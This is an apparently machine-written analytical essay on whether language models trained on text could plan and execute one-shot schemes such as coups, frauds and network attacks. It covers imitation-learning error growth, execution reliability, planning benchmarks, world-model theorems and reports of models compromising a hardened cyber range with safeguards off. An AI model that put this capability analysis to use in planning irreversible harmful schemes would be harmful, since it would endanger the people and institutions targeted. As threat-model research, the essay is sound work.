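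Fictional plans only have to work in the story, and some storytelling conventions give a misleading picture of planning. When characters explain a plan in full beforehand, it often goes wrong, because readers would find it tedious to watch it unfold exactly as described. Writers often hide the plans that work until the end. A language model imitating these stories could learn that detailed preparation leads to disaster. Novelists also skip the weeks of waiting, the paperwork and the approaches to people who said no, which take up much of a real scheme.

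A model can correct for some of the bias in these accounts. Histories and thrillers use different language, and a model that tells them apart predicts both better, so pretraining favours learning the difference. The training text also includes work by scholars such as Powell and Thyne, who discuss the biases. But a request for a plan may resemble the opening of a thriller as much as a page of history, and the training loss rewards reproducing slanted accounts faithfully. A model also cannot recover conversations that nobody wrote down, even if it can identify the biases in the record.

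### Skill that its owner cannot write down

Written accounts would leave out some knowledge even if every plotter told the whole truth. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He argued that skill cannot consist entirely of consulting instructions, because it takes skill to apply an instruction sensibly. If that skill also consisted of consulting instructions, applying those would take further skill, and so on without end.

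In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and he called the knowledge we cannot put into words tacit. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering into each fall, but most could not state this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off at first.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the history of nuclear weapons' spread and the recollections of designers. They concluded that even in a field full of equations and documents, design depends partly on knowledge that people carry and that words, equations and diagrams do not capture. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented", and a country that later wanted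 them would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy them.

In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi described how the first atomic bomb designers misjudged their task. Physicists on the Manhattan Project expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. This matters for imitators because experts who understood the theory could not tell from it how much practical work remained. The designers' recollections are weaker evidence, since people may overestimate how hard they would be to replace.

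### A laboratory trial of written advice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether written advice improves performance. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

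Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

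Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed in the group without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

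The secondary results were somewhat more favourable to the models. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

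Some of these results fit the idea that text leaves out tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to think less of them, while those without increasingly believed that models would have helped.

Two other findings do not fit so well. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. People can evidently build some tacit skill from videos and practice. In the DNA task, much of the trouble was in the text itself. A DNA sequence is a string of letters and can be written down exactly, but the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.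 Novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. The failures therefore had at least two causes, and the trial does not show how much each contributed.

Hong and colleagues also compared people using language models with people using the internet, so both groups had access to a large written record. More than 90% of each group still failed to complete the core tasks in the time available. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, which plotters cannot do with a coup.

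The trial provides little evidence about what a model could do with direct control of equipment, because people did all the hands-on work. It is also dated, because the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the final weeks and are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill at getting help from them are all likely to improve.

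### Schemes made of messages and code

Laboratory work is especially hard to learn by imitating text. A fraud may consist almost entirely of emails and payments, and an attack on a computer network may consist of commands and code. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information in words or symbols, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. Written accounts of frauds and network attacks seem to leave out much less than accounts of laboratory work.

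The objection is good, and the way imitation works strengthens it. A fraudster's email and the code used in a network attack are part of the crime, whereas a journalist's report of a robbery only describes it. A model that learns from such emails and code can pick up skills their writers never explained, much as it learns grammar from people who couldn't state the rules. By imitating text, it can therefore gain tacit knowledge of how to persuade someone in writing, but not a feel for using a drill.

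Conspirators try to keep their messages secret, so training data contains relatively few complete exchanges in which one person persuades another to take part in a crime. It contains far more finished programs, because people often publish code. Even when a conspirator's email survives, the record may not include the phone call that made it convincing.

A message may also work only because of who sent it. Luttwak describes the modern state as a machine in which officials carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Singh found that coups succeed more often when senior generals lead them, partly because they have connections and influence. A model can reproduce a general's order word for word, but it lacks the rank and years of acquaintance that made soldiers obey.

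Coups are closer to this kind of scheme than to laboratory work. They depend heavily on promises, orders and announcements, and about half fail, often because other people do not respond as the plotters hoped. An officer who has asked a colleague to join a coup cannot take the question back, whereas a programmer can usually run code on a copy of a system and correct it before using it.

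## Can a model carry out the plans it can describe?

A model that has written a good plan still has to complete every step of it. Sceptics argue that imitation doesn't teach this, because a model trained on accounts of schemes has learned only to describe them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Long plans are harder to execute because they have more steps at which something can go wrong.

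### How an imitator's errors accumulate

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known theoretical reason to doubt that imitators can complete long tasks. Suppose a learner trained on an expert's demonstrations picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. When the learner acts on its own, its first mistake may lead to a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. If a task has T steps and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

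*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a short derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A learner that is completely lost from then on loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected loss is therefore the sum, over every step t, of

ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1).

With ε = 0.001, the learner loses about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the learner lost only the steps on which it made mistakes, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

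Mistakes do this much damage in some tasks, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in many tasks they do not. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over a task of T steps, a learner that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches has a loss at most uTε higher than the expert's. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow with T².

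To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues had the expert correct the learner's own choices during training. Pretraining does not include this kind of correction.

### When longer tasks are no harder to imitate

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that stored demonstrations can be enough to learn even long tasks if training uses the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does.

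Ross and Bagnell took the error rate ε as given and worked out how much damage it could do. Foster and colleagues asked how closely a learner can match the expert over a whole run after seeing n complete demonstrations. The logarithmic loss adds up over a run, so minimising it means choosing the policy (the rule for picking actions) that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. This limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, and a learner that never departs never gets lost. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

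8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of steps does not appear in the limit, so if the only reward is 1 for final success, R is 1 and the limit is the same for 20 steps as for 2,000, provided the number of candidate policies does not grow with the length of the task. That assumption is reasonable for a language model because it uses the same parameters for every token.

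A heist or coup also ends in a single success or failure, but this result's guarantee depends on other conditions too. It assumes that the learner could in principle reproduce the expert's policy exactly, from the same information. It also assumes complete records of the expert's own runs, whereas a history of a coup is a partial retelling by someone else. Human experts also vary in what they do, and for such experts, halving the limit on the shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

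Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that imitators did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer. Results for text generation were largely similar but less clear-cut. They acknowledge that imitation from stored data is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. Quadratic growth is therefore avoidable, but the conditions for avoiding it are hard to meet when the demonstrations are written accounts of plots.

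### Two hundred steps

Suppose a plan has 200 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any unrepaired failure ruins the plan. If failures are independent and none are repaired, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the actor repairs nine in ten errors before they do lasting damage, only one step in a thousand ruins the plan, and the chance of success rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

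Sinha and colleagues turn this calculation around to find the longest task that an actor can complete with a given probability s. If each step works with probability p, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An actor that is 99% reliable on each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A small improvement in reliability per step can therefore make it feasible to complete a task ten times as long.

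An actor can repair only mistakes that can be undone. If k of the 200 steps are irreversible and the actor repairs nine in ten errors on the others, the chance of success is 0.99^k × 0.999^(200−k).

| Irreversible steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 13% |

Many important steps in a coup or fraud cannot be undone, such as making a threat, sending a forged invoice or announcing that the president has fallen. Some mistakes also stay hidden until it is too late. For example, plotters may learn that a colonel has informed on them only when the police arrive.

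An actor can compensate by checking irreversible steps more carefully before taking them. If the checks catch nine in ten of the errors in those steps, the chance of success returns to 82%. A model can reread a message as often as needed before sending it, which would catch a wrong name or date but would not reveal that the recipient is disloyal.

The steps in a real plan are also not independent, and a good plan includes alternatives. The figures show only how quickly small error rates can add up and how important it is to be able to correct errors.

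### Working out the right choice and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model identifies the right action and then does something else. The test was a version of the slot-machine problem, in which the model sees a row of buttons with unknown average payouts and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible.

In a standard strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound), the player gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest score. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often. The bonus prevents the player from giving up on a good button after one unlucky press.

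Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 problems, its calculations identified the correct button 87% of the time. Yet even with a correct calculation, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the greedy choice, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

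The models also explored too little when left to choose their own strategy. With 10 buttons, the versions of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 on average. When the record of earlier presses contained many repeats of one button, the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the rewards it had given, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining, which is plausible because a pattern that has repeated many times in a text usually continues.

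These results seem to support the sceptics, but another experiment in the paper supports the opposite view. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate 32,000 complete runs by a program that followed UCB. The trained model did about as well as UCB, although it received no rewards during this training. It succeeded whether or not the demonstrations included written reasoning.

So imitation can teach a model to apply a method as well as describe it, if the demonstrations show someone applying it. The original model had probably read many explanations of UCB but few records of anyone applying it press by press. Training text likewise contains far more accounts of plots than step-by-step records of people carrying them out.

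Greediness matters less for a one-off outcome. With only one press left, the right choice is the button with the best results so far, since the planner can't use anything it learns from that press. Exploration matters earlier, while the planner is still finding out who can be trusted or which door is open. The models were also small or medium-sized and are now old. Schmied and colleagues expected the findings to carry over to larger models but did not test this.

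### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

A model that fails at a long task may have had a bad plan, or it may have carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by supplying the plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

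All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce a similar failure rate.

The model's reliability declined during the run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not the main problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

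We would expect self-conditioning from a good imitator of text. A document that already contains many arithmetic errors will probably contain more, so a model that predicts the document well will produce more errors. This resembles the process Ross and Bagnell described, in which one mistake creates conditions that make the next more likely.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had trained these versions with rewards, which may have made them less likely to simply continue the text. The models also did not see their reasoning from previous turns, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Hiding earlier turns from models without written reasoning also helped, which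 supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

In a final test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. None of the models that answered immediately could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. Among those that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every addition had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5 would get about 1 in 10,000 additions wrong.

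Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. Adding numbers doesn't require choosing among many possible actions, and a model could in principle add them in any order. Still, the test shows that a model can fail to carry out a plan it has in full, and that models got much better at carrying out such plans within a few years.

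### False first steps

The text a model has already written can also help it plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a prompt written by a person differs subtly from the language a model produces itself, so the model is less certain how to continue and falls back on general habits. As the model writes more, it becomes more certain and commits to a plan.

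In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters produce 69 sequences of 60 random guesses at people's heights. They tested how well the models' internal activity predicted the guess about three steps later. The prediction was weak early in a sequence, but later it explained almost 80% of the variation for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

Committing more strongly to a plan is useful only if the plan is good, and random guesses have no right answers. The models also chose the most probable token at every step, so the numbers may have become more predictable just because the sequences had become repetitive.

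The second experiment did have a right answer. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. Their first numbers were often too low, and later ones moved towards the true average. When the true average was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama instead continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. But this change brought Llama's first number significantly closer to the true average in only three of the seven conditions, and moved it further away in two. It made no significant difference for Qwen in any condition.

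The evidence that a model's own text improves its planning is therefore mixed, and comes from two small models generating numbers. If the pattern holds more widely, it would be particularly harmful in plans whose first step is irreversible, such as the first approach to a possible accomplice. A model can correct itself a few sentences into a draft without harm if it has not yet sent the message.

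### Retrieving a plan or working one out

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models retrieve approximate plans from text they have seen, and cannot reliably work out a plan or check one. They proposed using models to suggest plans and separate, dependable programs to verify them.

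In a well-known test, researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the planner must work out how to build a particular stack by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. The researchers then replaced the familiar terms with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The rules stayed the same, so the renamed puzzle would be no harder for a conventional planning program, but GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems. It had apparently relied on having read about stacking blocks.

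This was good evidence about the models of the time, but later models did better. In September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but fewer than a quarter of a set that needed at least 20 steps. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested GPT-5 on harder planning problems. It solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming the terms still lowered its score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

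So familiar wording still helped these models, but they could also work out plans without it. The sharp improvement came with models that had learned to reason through reward-based training, so it does not refute Kambhampati's view of what models learn from text alone.

### Long tasks in 2026

Newer models complete tasks far longer than these puzzles. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures their length by how long a human expert needs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

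METR's measurements have not kept up with the models since then. In January, METR (2026) wrote that the latest models could do all but relatively few of its tasks. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, METR had logged no further update by 6 October.

The 50% horizon is also a poor guide for someone with a single attempt, who would want much better odds. METR's data suggest that failures do not occur at a constant rate. If they did, the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time would be only about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so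 much of the uncertainty was about which tasks it could do at all. Someone planning a one-off task would need to know beforehand which kind it was, and might have no way to tell without a similar task to practise on.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but 25% of assignments to write code for running models.

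Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement on research tasks may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. In research, someone can usually find such mistakes and try again.

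On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

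Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions of the test. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked recent security updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

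Even with these conditions, the result is hard to explain if models can only describe plans. The models received an objective but no plan. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. If the model wrote only 1% of those tokens, and any wrong token made the run fail, a 78% success rate would require an error rate of about 1 in 3 million tokens. The model far more likely made many mistakes and recovered from them.

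The conditions also made recovery easier, because no defenders were there to respond to a failed attempt. A real intruder might get only one chance before a defender noticed, like an officer who approaches the wrong colleague about a coup. The test is therefore strong evidence that models can carry out long plans when they can fix their mistakes, but much weaker evidence about plans with many irreversible steps.

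These successes also don't show what imitation achieves by itself, because the models had received *outcome reward*, a training signal that depends only on whether a whole attempt succeeded. OpenAI was still using reward training in 2026, when it paused some of that work after a security incident (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). A model may have learned from text what an expert would try, and from rewards how to notice a mistake and keep going. To separate the two contributions, researchers would need to compare a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, with the version that later received rewards on the same long tasks.

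## Can a model fit a known plan to a situation that has never occurred?

A model can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still fail because the plan does not suit the situation. Every coup or robbery differs from earlier ones in its place, people and timing, though most of these differences do not affect the result. In the failed Turkish coup of 2016, one difference that mattered was that the president could reach the public by phone. Someone with only one attempt has to work out beforehand which differences matter, because they cannot learn this by failing and trying again.

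A model's simplest option is to copy a plan it has read, which works if the new situation matches the old one in every respect that matters. A model can also recombine parts of several plans. If it has read ten accounts of robberies, each with 20 steps, and can take each step from any account, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, nearly all of them new. But parts that worked separately may not work together. If one gang entered a building disguised as cleaners and another cut off the lights, a gang that did both would attract attention, because cleaners need light to work.

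To choose well among these combinations, a model has to predict how each would turn out. It needs a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts how situations change, including in response to actions. For an action a in situation s, the chance of eventual success is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, P is the probability of reaching it, and V is the chance of success from there. A model that only copies or recombines never makes this calculation, even roughly. Its plan may still happen to fit, so a single success in a new situation is weak evidence of prediction. Repeated success is much harder to put down to luck.

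### What reliable success implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent can reliably reach many multi-step goals only if its choices encode a world model. They assume the world has a finite number of states and the agent always sees the current one. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

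The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues showed that an observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

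√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer can estimate a probability from the agent's choices by offering it a series of either-or goals. Suppose a guard grants a request 35% of the time, and the agent will make the request 20 times. For each number k, the agent must commit beforehand to either "the guard agrees at most k times" or "the guard agrees more than k times". The chance of at most 6 agreements is 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. A perfect agent therefore picks "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 onwards. The observer, seeing the choice switch between 6 and 7, can infer that the guard agrees about a third of the time without watching the guard. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but this matters less as the number of requests grows.

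For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. At depth 501, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode this probability to within 0.1. So even a mediocre planner needs an accurate world model to carry out long plans.

The proof applies however the agent learned, so it covers imitators. An imitator that reliably reaches many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of the world it acts in. Richens and colleagues mention an agent that must succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it. Such an agent would also need a world model.

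The theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, but Richens and colleagues caution that it does not prove the agent uses that model to plan. A table listing the right choice for every goal would encode the same probabilities. However, the number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no training text could list them all. An imitator that keeps succeeding at goals absent from its training text must be working out its choices, which is at least a limited form of foresight. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may know how the world works and still plan badly.

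No real agent is equally good at everything, so Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

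### New goals and new worlds

The theorem is about new goals in a familiar world. It assumes that the world's rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible steps. The guard example needs 20 requests to the same guard, whereas a plotter can ask a colonel to join a coup only once. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a one-off outcome. At most, it applies to recurring patterns that a planner can draw on, such as how officers tend to respond to offers.

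It also allows an agent to be competent overall while knowing little about rare events. At depth 51 with δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 1% can be as high as 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself. A plan that can be tried only once may fail because of such an event.

An earlier theorem applies more directly to unprecedented situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which adapts well to a wide range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model represents what causes what, not just what tends to occur together. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment by making random decisions, so has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

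Suppose that coup plotters who broadcast a claim of victory succeed more often than those who do not. The broadcast may persuade wavering officers to join, or plotters who are already winning may find it easier to capture a studio. Both explanations predict the same pattern in the record of past coups, but only the first gives plotters a reason to risk soldiers on taking a studio. A model cannot determine which explanation is right from the pattern alone. It would need other evidence, such as officers' accounts of why they changed sides.

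Richens and Everitt also made the strong assumptions that the agent knows what has changed and copes with changes to every part of its environment. Their proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, whereas the decisions in a coup change it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that change the environment.

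Plotters also cannot see everything that matters, such as who is secretly loyal to the government. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the situation and may act at random. In the proof, however, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then wanders at random until it happens to reach the goal, possibly without noticing. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if delay were penalized. It also does not hold in general for goals defined by what the agent can observe. Coup plotters have little time to wander, so this extension offers little reassurance about coups.

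In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that the original condition is too demanding for real agents. They proved that any imperfect agent of a common type, whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state, will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. On a transition that the agent handles well, their guarantee is tighter than the earlier theorem's. With n = 50, δ = 0.1 and a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.04 instead of 0.11.

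This approach suits long plans, because they often depend on a few critical steps. For example, an agent shopping on a website can't finish its task if it can't log in. But the procedure of Lu and colleagues certifies that the agent understands a step by comparing its apparent estimate with the true probability, which nobody knows for a one-off event. Working out how likely the colonel was to agree would be much of the planner's problem.

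### Does learning to predict teach a model to look ahead?

The 2025 theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Pretraining scores a language model on one token at a time, so it might seem to produce short-sighted agents.

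A model often has to look beyond the next token to predict it well. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model has to work out that the following word starts with a vowel. Similarly, a model can better predict what a far-sighted planner will write next if it works out where the plan is going.

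Some of the best evidence that imitation can produce look-ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its neural network without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one could not.

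For each puzzle, researchers identified the square where a piece would land on the third move, counting both players' moves. They then replaced the network's internal activity for that square with its activity from a slightly altered position. On average, this weakened the network's preference for the correct first move by about the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among other squares with no obvious role in the first move, even the most influential had less than a third of this effect. A simple program could also identify the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represented a future move and used it to choose the present one.

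This network learned by imitating recorded searches by an earlier version of Leela, and it came to look ahead without running that version's search. But it also estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, so its training probably used the results of games as well as the moves. Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard puzzles and did not test whether the network compared several lines of play.

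*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network does consider several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that tendencies learned in training can override this look-ahead. A chess network can therefore resemble the language models that calculated the right button in the slot-machine test and then pressed another.

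The best-known example in language models is a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already representing possible rhymes at the break between the lines. When the researchers altered this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. The model had apparently selected the rhyme first and then written a line that led to it.

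Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out to measure how common this is. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare for it. They argue that being able to read the future word from the model's activity is not enough, because a program that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but doesn't plan.

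Researchers tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its representation of words like "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an". When smaller models got the article wrong, amplifying the same kind of representation often corrected the error.

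The results for couplets were weaker. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they rarely shaped the line to fit it. So a language model can plan ahead when rhyming, but this is far from universal. Both Qwen3 and Claude had received further training after pretraining, so these experiments do not isolate what models learn from prediction alone.

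*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to work several steps ahead internally before choosing each token. Models trained this way did better at Sudoku than models trained only to predict the next token. So although next-token training can produce some look-ahead, it produces less than a model could learn.

In these language experiments, the models looked ahead by a few words at most, but a coup requires predicting what other people will do over days or months. Models can write these predictions down before they act, which makes them easier to check.

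### A crisis with no precedent

Nobody has ever used nuclear weapons in a crisis between two nuclear powers, so no language model can have learned from the results of doing so. Models have learned about nuclear strategy only from histories of near misses, novels and the work of theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three leading models of the time would use this knowledge.

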